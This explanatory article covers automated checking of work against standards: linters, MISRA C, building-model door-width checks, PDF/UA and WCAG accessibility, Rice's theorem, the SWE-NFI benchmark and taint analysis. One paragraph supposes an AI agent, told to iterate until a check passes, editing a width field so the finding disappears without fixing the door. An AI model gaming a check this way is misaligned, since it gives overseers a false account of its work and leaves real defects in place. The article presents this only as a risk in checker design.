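# Automated checks against standards: linters, static analysis and building-code checking

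## What it means to check work against a standard automatically

Automated checking against a standard means using a computer program to test whether a piece of work meets a published or agreed set of requirements. The program reads the work, or a digital description of it, and lists the places where the work breaks a rule. Programmers check source code against coding guidelines, architects and building officials check digital designs against building codes, and web developers check pages for barriers to disabled users.

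A standard is any such set of requirements, and a clause is one requirement within it. A clause's purpose is the result it is meant to secure. The purpose of a clause on corridor width may be safe escape from a fire, even if the wording mentions only inches. A check is a program that applies one rule to a piece of work and reports whether the work meets it. Each violation it reports is a finding, which many tools call a warning, alert or issue.

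### The four parts of a check

Every check needs a machine-readable version of the work, a formal rule, a program that applies the rule, and a report. Two small cases, one from software and one from building, show how these parts fit together.

In the programming language Python, the line `import numpy as np` loads a library of ready-made code. If nothing else in the file uses that library, the line is unnecessary. A linter is a tool that checks source code against style and coding rules without running it, and most linters for Python have a rule about unused imports. Ruff's *unused-import (F401)*, the documentation of one such rule, gives the example of a file that imports numpy but calculates the area of a circle without using it. It explains that unused imports slow the program down, make the code harder to read, and risk creating import cycles, in which two files each need the other loaded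 first.

In the building example, clause 404.2.3 of the 2010 ADA Standards, the design rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act, requires a door opening to have a clear width of at least 32 inches. For a swinging door, according to Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*, this is measured between the face of the door and the stop (the strip on the frame that the door closes against) with the door open at 90 degrees. Many architects now use building information modelling, or BIM, which stores a design as a database of objects such as walls, doors and rooms. They exchange these models in an open file format, IFC, which a program called a model checker can read.

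| Part | Unused import | Narrow door |
|---|---|---|
| Work in machine-readable form | The Python source file | The building model, with one object for each door |
| Formal rule | Some code in the file must use every name that an import brings in | Every door on an accessible route must have a clear width of 32 inches or more |
| Program | A linter | A model checker |
| Report | The file, the line and the unused name | The door's identifier, its width and the required width |

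The top row takes no extra work for the linter, since source code is already exact text. The door takes more care. buildingSMART's *IfcDoor*, the official definition of a door object in IFC, has an optional field for overall width, which holds the width of a box around the whole door opening. The clear width is smaller because the open door and the stop take up some of the space. The *Fair Housing Act Design Manual*, from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), puts the clear opening of a 32-inch door at only 30 to 30½ inches. So a rule that compares the overall width with 32 will pass a door that misses the requirement by an inch and a half or more. A more careful rule would calculate the clear width from the door's other dimensions or require a larger overall width. The IFC definition also lists a property called HandicapAccessible, but a check that reads it relies on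 whatever somebody typed there.

The narrow door that goes unreported is a false negative, a violation that the check misses. A false positive is the opposite error, a finding reported against work that meets the rule. Checks for unused imports can produce many false positives in Python packages. A package often has a file named `__init__.py`, which may import things it doesn't use itself, purely so that other people can reach them by a shorter path. Pylint's *unused-import / W0611*, the equivalent rule in another linter, skips these files by default. This avoids many false positives, but it also misses any imports in those files that serve no purpose.

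### Decision tables and lint

Building engineers ran into the problem of the formal rule early. Fenves (1966), in *Tabular Decision Logic for Structural Design*, proposed setting out engineering decisions as tables of yes-or-no conditions, and noted that the technique depends on having clear, precise rules to start from. Three years later Fenves, Gaylord and Goel (1969), in *Decision Table Formulation of the 1969 AISC Specification*, rewrote the American Institute of Steel Construction's rules for steel buildings in this form. Their introductory example covers the pressure that a steel bearing plate may put on the masonry beneath it:

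| Condition | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support is sandstone or limestone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Support is brick in cement mortar | No | Yes | No | No |
| Support is concrete | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plate area is more than a third of the support's area | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| **Allowable pressure** | 0.40 ksi | 0.25 ksi | 0.25 × concrete strength | 0.375 × concrete strength |

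One ksi is a thousand pounds per square inch. The user determines whether each of the four conditions is met, finds the matching column, and reads off the allowable pressure. Under a second table, the plate is satisfactory if the load divided by the plate's area is no greater than the allowable pressure.

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and these columns cover six. Most of the other ten are impossible, since a support cannot be both brick and concrete. But a support could be made of a fourth material, such as granite, and the table has no column for it. Fenves and colleagues added an "else" rule for such gaps, so that the user learns when none of the stated provisions applies. An "else" rule also suits a door whose model contains no usable width. Anyone setting up a check has to decide what happens in that case, because a program that counts "no answer" as a pass will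 report no problems in an empty model.

Their reasons for the project still hold. The specification was written for experienced engineers, who could use their own judgement where the wording was loose. By 1969 computer programs were doing much of the detailed design work, and junior engineers often wrote them and had to decide what the ambiguous passages meant. A finished program might process more designs than an experienced engineer could in a lifetime, but those interpretations could be so deep in the code that the people responsible for a building did not know them and could not find anyone who did.

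In software, the name "linter" and much of the practice come from lint, a program that Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s. Johnson (1978), in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, describes a tool that reads C source files and reports likely bugs, wasteful constructions and code that may fail on other machines. Its reports included unused variables and functions. Lint was separate from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so the compiler could stay fast while lint did the slower and fussier comparison across files.

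Johnson acknowledged that lint could not always determine whether a program ever calls a particular function. The answer may depend on the program's input, and some questions of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them for every program. Lint therefore used an approximation, treating any function mentioned in the code as one the program can call. Johnson also recognized that messages that something "might be a bug" are easy to produce, and that when too many of them are false positives, they lose credibility and obscure the ones that matter.

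Sometimes lint flagged code that the programmer knew was fine. For those cases, Johnson provided special comments, described under the heading "Shutting Lint Up", that programmers could put in the code to switch off particular messages. These comments are early examples of what programmers now call a suppression, an instruction in the code or settings that stops a tool from reporting a finding.

The paper reports near its end that users told Johnson immediately when lint objected to something correct, but usually did not notice when it missed an error. If that holds for checking tools generally, as seems likely, complaints will push developers to remove false positives but hardly ever to look for false negatives.

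### Cost and consistency

Most of the work of automating a check comes at the beginning, when somebody has to read the clause, decide what it means, write the rule and test it. This can be expensive, and Fenves and colleagues worried that the money tied up in design programs was discouraging revisions of the specification itself. Once the rule exists, each run takes only a little computer time. Ruff comes with more than 800 rules and, by its developers' figures, runs 10 to 100 times as fast as earlier linters, so a programmer can run it after every edit. The same rule applied to the same file also gives the same answer each time.

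An expert, by contrast, needs roughly as much time to inspect the hundredth design as the first. Experts also disagree. An industry project called AutoCodes set out to compare automated checking with ordinary plan review, and for a baseline it submitted the same 137 plan sheets for a Target store to building officials in 13 US jurisdictions. *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, an article in the construction magazine Engineering News-Record (ENR), reports that the manual reviews were so erratic that the group scaled the project back. Bill Gould, a committee member, told ENR that the group did not really know what the reviewers had checked. The International Code Council, which took part, reported as one finding that inconsistent review was "the norm, not the exception".

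This was a single store design, and the project's members wanted automation to succeed (Gould was marketing director at one of the companies involved). The result is still striking because the reviewers' task was easy. They checked only access and egress (how people get in and out), and ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours* explains that the committee chose this area because its rules rest largely on objective distances and geometry. If officials disagree about these rules, they are unlikely to agree more closely on clauses that call for judgement.

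But a program's consistency is less valuable than it first appears. If the rule's author misread the clause, the program repeats the misreading on every design it checks, whereas thirteen officials will at least make different mistakes. The consistency also doesn't extend from one program to another. Fenves and colleagues pointed out that organisations were each writing their own version of the steel rules and could compare them only by running an exhaustive set of test problems. An inspector standing in front of a door can also notice something that no rule covers.

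### Passing the check, meeting the clause, serving the purpose

Passing the check, meeting the clause and serving the clause's purpose are three different things, but it is easy to hear "the design passed" and assume all three. The door example shows how a design can do some of these and not others.

The width clause is meant to let people in wheelchairs through, and the US fair housing regulation that HUD quotes requires doors wide enough for that. A 32-inch door passes the crude check on overall width but fails the clause because its clear opening is too small. A wider door at an office's front entrance, with a clear opening of exactly 32 inches, meets the clause and passes a properly written check, but it may be very heavy. The U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards* explains that the standards limit the force needed to open most interior doors to 5 pounds but set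 no limit for exterior hinged doors, which need a stronger closing force to latch against wind and air pressure. People often complain that these doors are hard to open, and someone in a wheelchair can be stuck outside one even though it meets clause 404.2.3.

Work can also fail a clause and still serve its purpose fairly well. HUD accepts a standard 34-inch door inside a dwelling, where it gives about 31⅝ inches of clear width, but the same opening would fail at the main entrance, where the full 32 inches applies. When HUD set the 32-inch figure, builders argued for some leeway. In a reply reproduced in Corada's *Minimum Clear Opening*, HUD conceded that most wheelchairs could probably get through a slightly narrower doorway, but said this would not give ready access to a person who uses the door constantly at home. It also acknowledged that wider doors might make passage easier still. The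 32-inch figure is a judgement about what is good enough for most people, so measuring a doorway precisely cannot guarantee that it will suit a particular person.

The unused import has the same three layers, and deleting the line usually satisfies the check, the rule and its purpose. But Ruff also treats an import as intentional if it repeats the name, as in `from module import member as member`, which signals that the file is passing the name on to other code. Writing an unneeded import this way removes the finding but leaves the slower start and the clutter. Deleting an import can also be a mistake. Johnson observed that if a function does a necessary job and nothing calls it, something is wrong with the program. Likewise, an unused import may be a sign that the programmer forgot to write a step, and deleting the import removes that sign.

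How much harm these gaps do depends on what the author of the work is trying to achieve. An architect who designs for wheelchair users and then runs a model checker will mostly get a pass because the doors are wide enough, so the pass is decent evidence about the doors. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor and a command line, may instead have instructions to keep working until the check passes. Because each run takes little effort, the agent can try one change after another until the finding disappears. Widening a doorway might mean moving a wall and redrawing the room behind it, while changing the number in the width field takes one edit, and a check that reads only that field will pass either way. A contractor whose payment depends on the report has a similar incentive.

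Johnson designed lint on the assumption that its user wanted a working program. When a programmer explicitly converted one type of data into another, Johnson reasoned that the programmer had "clearly signaled his intentions", so by default lint allowed the conversion, however odd it looked. He also wrote that lint "can afford to be wrong", because its mistakes were merely annoying. That was fair for a tool that advised the person running it. But when passing a check releases a payment or merges code, a false negative means that faulty work is accepted, and whoever discovers the checker's mistake has little reason to report it.

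## Deciding which clauses of a standard a machine can check

A standard usually mixes requirements that a program can check with requirements that it can't, and the wording rarely marks the difference. A contract that calls for compliance covers both "Lines shall not exceed 100 characters" and "error handling shall be adequate." So somebody has to sort the standard's clauses before anyone accepts work because it passed an automated check. Otherwise, only the clauses that the tool happens to cover will be enforced, and the toolmaker will in effect have chosen them.

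Four groups are enough for most purposes:

| Group | What settles the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable from the work alone | What is in the work | Function names are in lower case |
| Checkable only approximately | What the work does when it runs | The program never reads a variable before setting it |
| Checkable with added information | Facts from outside the work | The code uses only libraries on the approved list |
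| A matter of judgement | A considered opinion | The caption explains the picture well |

### A procedure for sorting clauses

1. Set aside passages that require nothing. Standards contain definitions, clarifications and pointers to other clauses, and these need no check of their own.
2. Write beside each remaining clause its purpose, which is easiest to find by asking what could go wrong if people ignored the clause.
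3. Split any clause that contains more than one requirement. "Each function has an accurate comment" is really two, since the comment has to exist and it has to be accurate.
4. Imagine two competent reviewers with the same work and the same documents. If they could reach different answers without either of them making a mistake, the clause is a matter of judgement.
5. Otherwise, list what the reviewers would need to look at. If the list includes anything outside the delivered work, such as a site survey or a contract, the clause needs added information.
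6. Ask whether the answer depends on how the work behaves or only on what is in it. For software, a program can usually only approximate an answer about behaviour.
7. Record the group, and name the tool or person responsible for the clause.

The words "without either of them making a mistake" matter in step 4 because people can also disagree when one of them is wrong. The building officials in the AutoCodes project disagreed about distances and door widths, but those questions have right answers, so some of the officials must have got them wrong. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a caption is clear may both be reasonable. A clause that needs outside facts, and even then allows only an approximate check, belongs to two groups, and the record should show both.

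MISRA C, a set of guidelines for C programs in cars and other critical systems, offers a good model for the record. When a project claims to comply, MISRA (2020) requires the supplier to produce a "guideline enforcement plan". This is a table with a row for each guideline and columns for the compilers, the analysis tools and manual review, so that anyone can see how the supplier will detect violations. A guideline with no check is easy to spot as an empty row, but it would not appear in a tool's report. The supplier must also record the version and settings of every tool, with evidence that the tool can detect violations of the guidelines it is supposed to cover. The customer receives the plan and can ask for the supporting records.

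### Rules, directives and Rice's theorem

MISRA also sorts its guidelines into rules and directives, and most are rules. A rule places complete and objective requirements on the source code, independent of any design document or process. A directive cannot be defined in terms of the source code alone. It may refer to documentation or to what the program is supposed to do, and it may leave room for judgement, so tools sometimes interpret it differently.

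MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Directives and Rules* lists a directive that programs should call the functions that operate on a resource in an appropriate sequence. For a file, that presumably means opening it, reading it and closing it. A tool cannot work out the sequence for a supplier's motor controller until somebody writes it down, so the directive belongs with the clauses that need added information.

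MISRA then divides the rules into decidable and undecidable ones. A rule is decidable if a correctly configured, defect-free tool can always determine whether code complies with it. One decidable rule requires every switch statement (a C construct that picks one of several branches) to have a default branch.

Some decidable rules can be checked only against the whole program. For example, a name shared by several files must be defined in exactly one of them. AdaCore's *MISRA C*, a list of the guidelines in the 2025 edition, marks this rule as decidable, but no tool can verify it from a single file because another file may contain a second definition. A customer who receives one module from a contractor may therefore be unable to check the rule, even though a tool with access to the whole program could in principle always check it correctly.

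The unset variable from the table above is MISRA's example of an undecidable rule. A function g creates a variable x without giving it a value, passes the location of x to another function, f, and then returns x. The code complies if f always stores a value there and breaks the rule if f never does. But if f stores a value only under some condition, such as a sensor reading above a limit, whether the code complies depends on what happens when the program runs.

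A better tool would settle many such cases, but no tool can settle all of them. Suppose a perfect checker for this rule existed. Take any program P that sets every variable before reading it, and write a new program that runs P and then reads an unset variable. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine, for any P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

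Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no tool can determine for every program whether it ever divides by zero, leaks a password or returns the wrong total. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an "if" statement, which a tool can check by reading the text.

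The theorem rules out only a tool that is right about all programs. Many individual programs are simple enough for a tool to check correctly. The theorem also permits tools that err in only one direction. A tool can report everything it fails to prove safe, which produces false positives, or report only what it can prove wrong, which produces false negatives. MISRA describes the third possible answer to an undecidable rule as "Possibly", and warns that the absence of a message does not necessarily mean "Yes". Whoever sets up the check needs to know how the tool handles uncertain cases, as with a door that has no recorded width.

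Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing more cautiously, as MISRA suggests. A project can add its own rule that every variable must receive a value on the line that creates it. Unlike the original rule, this one is decidable, because a tool can check it by reading the text, and a program that follows it can never read an unset variable. However, a programmer may put in a zero to satisfy the new rule, and if f then fails to supply the real sensor reading, the program will carry on with the zero.

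MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder*, a guide to the company's own analyser, counts 51 undecidable rules. It gives the number that the analyser supports as 51 in one sentence and 44 in another. Support for an undecidable rule means only that the tool finds some of the possible violations, and a supplier who promises that a tool "covers" a rule may mean no more than that.

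MathWorks' *Decidable MISRA Coding Rules Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* describes a setting that selects only the decidable rules. Limiting a contract to these rules would be convenient, but it would leave out the rule on unset variables, which MISRA C makes mandatory, so a project may not break it even with a documented exception. The contract would still include the recommendation to declare an object inside a function if only that function uses it, which is mostly a matter of tidiness.

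Passing every rule would not be enough for MISRA compliance. Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification*, point out that MISRA C had 175 guidelines at the time but "does not coincide with them". MISRA C also calls for a documented development process and a preventive approach, in which programmers avoid risky constructions instead of looking for bugs afterwards.

### Presence and quality

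When a program can't check a clause about documents or web pages, the reason is usually that the check depends on meaning. PDF/UA is the international standard for PDF files that disabled people can use, for instance with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud. The PDF Association's *Matterhorn Protocol* (2014) divides this standard into 31 checkpoints containing 136 failure conditions, and marks each condition as one for software or a person to check.

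| How testers can determine it | Failure conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 87 | 64% |
| Usually human judgement | 47 | 35% |
| No specific test | 2 | 1% |

An earlier revision corrected the sorting by moving two conditions from software checks to human review, so even specialists can misclassify a clause at first.

Several conditions in the PDF Association's *Matterhorn Protocol checks* come in pairs, one for software to check and one for a person. Software can detect that a file has no title, but a person has to decide whether a title clearly identifies the document. If the file doesn't declare its language, software can detect that too, but a person has to notice when text declared as English is Portuguese. Software can also detect a picture with no alternative text, the description that a screen reader speaks in place of the picture.

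The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main standard for web pages, combine both halves in a single clause. WCAG has broad principles, such as that users must be able to perceive the content. Each principle contains guidelines, and each guideline contains success criteria, the clauses that a page passes or fails. Each criterion has a level, A, AA or AAA, and a site that aims for AA must meet all the criteria at levels A and AA. The criteria are written to be testable, but the test can be done by a person as well as by a program.

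Criterion 1.1.1 requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative "that serves the equivalent purpose", with some exceptions. A program can easily find an image with no text alternative at all. If a sales chart has the text alternative "chart", the program reports no error, but a blind reader learns nothing about the sales. An empty text alternative is even harder for a program to judge, because it is correct for a decorative border but wrong for the chart. Under step 3 of the procedure, a clause like this should become two rows in the table, so that passing the automated check doesn't look like meeting the whole clause.

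Programs can still help with clauses that require judgement. PowerMapper's *PDF/UA-1*, the list of rules in one commercial checker, includes a rule for alternative text that is just the name of the image file, and others for titles that are blank or still hold a placeholder. These rules catch some of the worst alternative text and titles, but they cannot confirm that the rest are good, so a person still has to review whatever passes.

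The same list shows how far a tool can lag behind what is possible. The checker has nine rules, which bear on seven of the 136 failure conditions, and only six of those seven are among the conditions that software alone can determine. The other 81 are open to software, but this product doesn't check them. So the standard's sorting sets an upper limit, and the buyer still has to compare it with the tool's own list. (How many real barriers such tools find is a further question, which only measurement can answer.)

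A language model can assess the quality of a chart's alternative text, so the label "human" no longer describes who can do the check. The PDF Association announced in *GAAD 2026* (2026) that "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" will replace "machine" and "human". It explained that some people had misread the old labels as legal requirements for auditors, and that the distinction had always been about reliability. An AI assessment may be useful, but it depends on context and can be wrong, so a check done by a model is still non-deterministic.

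It seems right to sort clauses by the kind of question involved rather than by who currently answers it. If a model reviews the alternative text, the clause still belongs in the judgement group, and somebody has to find out how often the model is wrong.

### Open-ended wording and recorded purposes

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions is an open-ended requirement. Whoever writes a rule decides in advance, for everyone, and accepts that the decision will sometimes be wrong. Thirty is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road at noon. An open-ended requirement can fit each case, but someone has to judge each one, and the driver and the police officer may disagree.

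Words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "sufficient" usually signal an open-ended requirement. "Where practicable" also makes the duty depend on costs and circumstances that may appear nowhere in the work. For example, projects should follow MISRA's advisory guidelines "as far as is reasonably practical". Many of these guidelines are decidable, so a tool can list every violation, but it cannot determine whether avoiding them would have been practical.

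When a contract uses a word like "adequate", the parties can leave the judgment to a named reviewer. They can also agree on a number in advance, such as a minimum brightness at floor level for "adequate lighting", which makes the clause checkable but gives it the faults of a rule. Or they can require a written justification and have a program check that one exists, though a worthless justification will pass.

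Anyone deciding how to check a clause needs to know what it is for. To pick a brightness figure, for example, they have to know whether the light is for reading or for finding the exit. Canada's model building codes are unusual in publishing this information clause by clause. The National Research Council of Canada's *Supplement to the NBC 2015* explains how the National Building Code does it. Division A sets out objectives, such as safety, and functional statements, which describe what parts of a building must do. One functional statement, listed in the Council's *Functional Statements*, is to minimize the risk of accidental ignition. Division B contains the detailed provisions, called acceptable solutions, most of which are linked to at least one objective and functional statement.

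The committees responsible for the code worked out these links by asking, for each existing provision, what undesirable things might happen if a building did not comply with it. The answer became an intent statement, often with a chain of consequences leading to one of the objectives. Provisions that only define a term or point to another provision have no objective, so their intent statements describe their role instead. This is much the same work as the first two steps of the sorting procedure, and anyone sorting a standard that lacks intent statements could ask the same question.

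The National Research Council of Canada's *Sentence 3.3.1.13.(1)* gives two intents for the provision on the size of door openings. One is to limit the probability that a small opening will delay people trying to reach safety in an emergency, and the other concerns delays to the emergency services. The American clause on door width exists for wheelchair users. Two rules may therefore set a minimum width for the same door for different reasons, and an argument that justifies a narrower door under one may be irrelevant to the other. If a check records only "width at least 32 inches", a reviewer cannot tell which argument applies.

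Every intent statement of this kind begins "to limit the probability". The committees chose the phrase deliberately, because no code can guarantee that a building will never collapse or catch fire. If the statements had used "to prevent", a building could comply fully with a requirement and still not meet its intent. The phrase accurately describes what compliance achieves, but it also makes the intent rather easy to satisfy, since almost any door limits the probability of delay to some extent. The intent statement identifies the danger, but the reviewer needs the provision itself to know how much protection is enough.

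Intent statements explain the code but are not formally part of it. They are used mainly to judge designs that depart from the acceptable solutions. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *shock of the new*, the chief building official under the earlier codes had to decide whether an alternative design gave the same level of performance, but most provisions had no stated intent to compare it with. Canada has kept the objective-based framework, and a 2025 report published by the Government of Canada proposes adding performance-based requirements as a parallel route within it.

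Coding standards can also record the purpose of each guideline. Bagnara and Hill classified each MISRA C guideline by its main rationale, to supplement MISRA's own classifications.

### How SWE-NFI turned guidelines into 92 rules

*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, sorts a large body of advice and keeps only the part that a machine can check. It aims to measure non-functional improvements, meaning changes that make code better without altering what it does. It covers five aspects of Python code: documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and logic patterns.

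The candidate rules came from three sources. A search of research papers produced several hundred, of which 35 were kept. Popular open-source projects supplied 314 discussions in which developers reported problems or asked for changes, all with at least ten comments and reactions. The third source was published guidance, including PEP 8, the official style guide for Python. One author extracted the rules and a second reviewed them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A rule had to describe a common practice and be measurable by static analysis without help from a person or a language model.

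The result was 92 executable rules. Of these, 71 are deterministic, meaning that a file either complies or doesn't. Of these 71, 17 require something, such as a particular style of function name, and 54 prohibit something, such as an error handler that catches every kind of error. The other 21 of the 92 rules compare a measurement with a threshold.

The score for an aspect is the share of its rules that the code satisfies. If an aspect has T rules and a file satisfies P of them, then

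S = P / T

and the improvement from a change is the new score minus the old one:

I = (P after − P before) / T

which Xue and colleagues multiply by 100. Documentation has 19 rules, so each is worth about 5.3 points. In one task, agents had to add type annotations (labels that state what kind of data a function accepts) and descriptions to a small debugging file. Claude Code's version gained 21.05 points and Codex's gained 10.53, which means that one satisfied four more rules than the original file and the other two more.

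All rules within an aspect count equally. Error handling has 12 rules, so code loses about 8 points for silently discarding errors and the same for having four error handlers where the limit is three. Most programmers would worry far more about the discarded errors.

The thresholds are partly convention. Cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one, may not exceed 10. Xue and colleagues took this limit from Thomas McCabe, who invented the measure and in 1976 called 10 a reasonable but "not magical" limit. Where no established numerical standard exists, they describe their thresholds as operational choices for the benchmark. The maximum of three error handlers and the requirement that 80% of the relevant places have descriptions or type labels seem to be such choices. A threshold also makes the score jump, so cutting a function's complexity from 30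 to 11 earns no credit on that rule, but cutting it by one more earns full credit.

The rules had to be statically measurable, which excluded many requirements. A rule can require a non-empty description but cannot check whether it is true. A rule can enforce the form of a name, but `process_data_2` passes even if the next programmer learns little from it. Rules also cannot determine whether a function should exist or belongs in another file.

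While building their benchmark, Xue and colleagues ran their checks on 226,955 changes to individual files, selected by keyword from work that well-known Python projects had accepted. The scores stayed the same for 211,914 of them (93%), rose for 6,775 and fell for 7,566. Keyword searches are loose, and many of these changes probably had nothing to do with the five aspects. The rules also miss partial fixes, since a developer who fixes nine of ten bad error handlers still has a file that breaks the rule. Even so, experienced maintainers accepted more changes that lowered the score than changes that raised it, so a higher score can hardly be the same thing as better code. Xue and colleagues advise developers to interpret violations in context and not to assume that every one must be fixed.

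### Ten clauses, sorted

Suppose a company is hiring a contractor to write an online payment service, and its coding standard has ten clauses. The last column below divides 100 units of expected harm among the clauses, based on how often the company thinks contractors would break each one and how much damage each violation would do. The figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past incidents.

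| Clause | Group | Left for people | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Files have no unused imports | Work alone | Nothing | 1 |
| 2. Names follow the house style | Work alone | Nothing | 1 |
| 3. No function has a complexity above 10 | Work alone | Nothing | 4 |
| 4. Every public function has a description | Work alone | Nothing | 2 |
| 5. Code never reads a variable before setting it | Approximate | Uncertain cases | 12 |
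| 6. Text from users never reaches a database command unfiltered | Approximate | Uncertain cases | 30 |
| 7. Code uses only approved libraries | Added information | Maintaining the list | 8 |
| 8. Error codes match the bank's specification | Added information | Entering the specification | 7 |
| 9. Descriptions are accurate | Judgement | Everything | 5 |
| 10. Error handling is adequate to the harm a failure could cause | Judgement | Everything | 30 |

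A program can fully check four clauses unaided, and six once somebody has supplied the list and the specification. It can partly check two more. People have to check clauses 9 and 10 themselves, and resolve whatever the tools leave uncertain under clauses 5 and 6.

A manager could truthfully report that eight of the ten clauses have automated checks. Those eight account for 65 units of harm, but this is still too generous, since the approximate checks will miss some violations. The better estimate multiplies the harm under each clause by the share of it that the check would catch, and divides the sum by the total harm. If the checks for clauses 1 to 4, 7 and 8 catch everything, and those for clauses 5 and 6 catch half, the calculation is:

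(8 + 15 + 0.5 × 42) / 100 = 44%

So checks on 80% of the clauses cover 44% of the risk. Nearly all of the uncertainty is in a few rows. If the database check catches only a fifth of the harm under clause 6, the total falls to 35%, while a complete failure of the check for unused imports would lower it by one percentage point.

The count of clauses also depends on how the writers divide the standard. If the company splits clause 2 into separate clauses for the names of functions, classes, constants, files and variables, the standard will have fourteen clauses, twelve of them with checks. Automated coverage will rise from 80% to 86%, but the contractor's work will be as risky as before.

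The Matterhorn Protocol is similar. Of its 87 conditions that software can check, 29 concern the technical details of fonts. Some of these matter a great deal, because a screen reader cannot speak a character that it can't identify. But only one condition covers whether the tags that guide a screen reader follow a logical order, and a person has to check it. A two-column report could pass all 87 software conditions and still be read aloud as nonsense, with half a sentence from the left column followed by half of one from the right. The PDF Association deliberately left severity out of the protocol, so the 64% is a share of conditions, not an estimate of how much of the harm to readers software would catch.

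To compare MISRA C with CERT C, another coding standard, MISRA (2025) goes beyond counting and rates how strongly its guidelines cover each weakness. Coverage is strong if a targeted guideline addresses the weakness, and weak if only directives or only Rule 1.3, a general rule against code whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, address it. A company could add a similar rating to its own table before it has any figures for harm.

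Any such figures will need revising once the contractor can run the checks. The contractor will then fix most of the reported faults before delivery, and those that remain will mostly be faults under clauses 9 and 10 and violations of clauses 5 and 6 that the tools miss.

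## How linters and static analysers check code

The standard for the payment service has one clause against unused imports and another against putting unfiltered user text into database commands. A tool can check the first by reading one file, but to check the second it may have to follow a piece of text through dozens of functions. Static analysers differ mainly in how far they follow the code. Following it further catches more violations but takes more computing time and usually more setup.

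### From text patterns to abstract interpretation

Android Lint, the analyser that comes with the tools for building Android apps, has a rule about SecureRandom, a Java class that generates unpredictable numbers for uses such as encryption keys. A programmer can call `setSeed` to give the generator a starting value, or seed. The rule forbids fixed seeds because they make the generated numbers predictable.

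The simplest check searches for a text pattern, such as `setSeed(` followed by a digit. This takes almost no time and works even on files that don't compile. But it also reports `setSeed(1234)` when it appears in a comment, or in a game that uses the ordinary Random class, where a repeatable sequence may be useful. It misses `setSeed(START)` when another line sets START to 1234.

A check on the syntax tree avoids some of these errors. A parser first turns the file into a tree, in which a function call is one node with the function's name and arguments beneath it. The pattern then describes nodes instead of characters, so it can't match a comment. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, print a shortened version of Android Lint's actual check, which works like this:

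1. Find each call to a method named `setSeed`.
2. Skip the call if it has no argument.
3. Skip it unless the method belongs to SecureRandom.
4. Try to work out the argument's value from the code.
5. If the value is a constant, report the call.

The tree contains only the method's name, so for step 3 the tool also has to look up the method's class, which requires access to the libraries the program uses. Checks like this one are still fast, and most linter rules do no further analysis. But they can miss a fixed seed that comes from a function in another file.

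Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. The tool keeps a set of facts about each variable, such as "may come from a user", and updates them line by line. Where two branches meet, it combines the facts from both, and it re-analyses each loop until the facts stop changing. Taint tracking applies this to untrusted data. Whoever sets it up lists the sources where such data enters, the sinks where it could do harm, and the functions that make it safe.

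```python
# app/web/search.py
name = request.args["name"]
rows = find_customers(name)

# app/data/customers.py
def find_customers(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

Here the web request is a source, so the tool marks `name` as tainted. The function adds `name` to `query`, which becomes tainted too. The tool reports the whole path because `query` then reaches `db.execute`, which is a sink. The flaw is serious because a user could type a quotation mark followed by their own database commands. A check that read one file at a time would probably miss it, because the web request and the database command are in different files.

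Taint tracking relies on lists of sources, sinks and filtering functions that somebody has to keep up to date. It misses sources and sinks that aren't listed, and it often loses track of data that the program saves to a file and reads back later. It produces false positives when a company's own filtering function isn't listed, or when a route depends on two conditions that can never both hold. Some tools follow each combination of branches separately to rule out impossible routes, but ten yes-or-no conditions in a row allow 1,024 combinations. On a large program, the analysis can take minutes or hours.

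Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, works through a program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. A common description is an interval. Suppose customers can pay in 1 to 12 instalments, and the code divides a fee among the instalments after the first:

n is in [1, 12]

d = n − 1, so d is in [0, 11]

fee / d may divide by zero

If the programmer puts the division inside `if n > 1`, the interval for n shrinks to [2, 12] and the one for d to [1, 11]. The analyser has then proved that the division is safe for every permitted number of instalments.

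The analyser makes each interval wide enough to contain every value that can occur, so it can't miss a division by zero. But an interval may also contain values that never occur. If the code sets `sign` to −1 for refunds and 1 for payments, the interval is [−1, 1], which includes zero, so the analyser will report a division by `sign` even though `sign` is never zero. Keeping a list of the individual values would remove this false positive but would take more time and memory.

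The method has worked best on programs with a simple, regular structure. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. Its developers had designed it for that kind of software. A web service that loads new libraries every month would be much harder to analyse.

### Why most tools accept missed violations

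An analyser is sound for a rule if it reports every violation, and precise if few of its findings are false positives. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that reports every line of code misses no violations and one that reports nothing raises no false positives. For rules about behaviour, Rice's theorem shows that no tool can report every violation in all programs without any false positives, so the toolmaker has to decide whether to accept missed violations, false positives or some of both.

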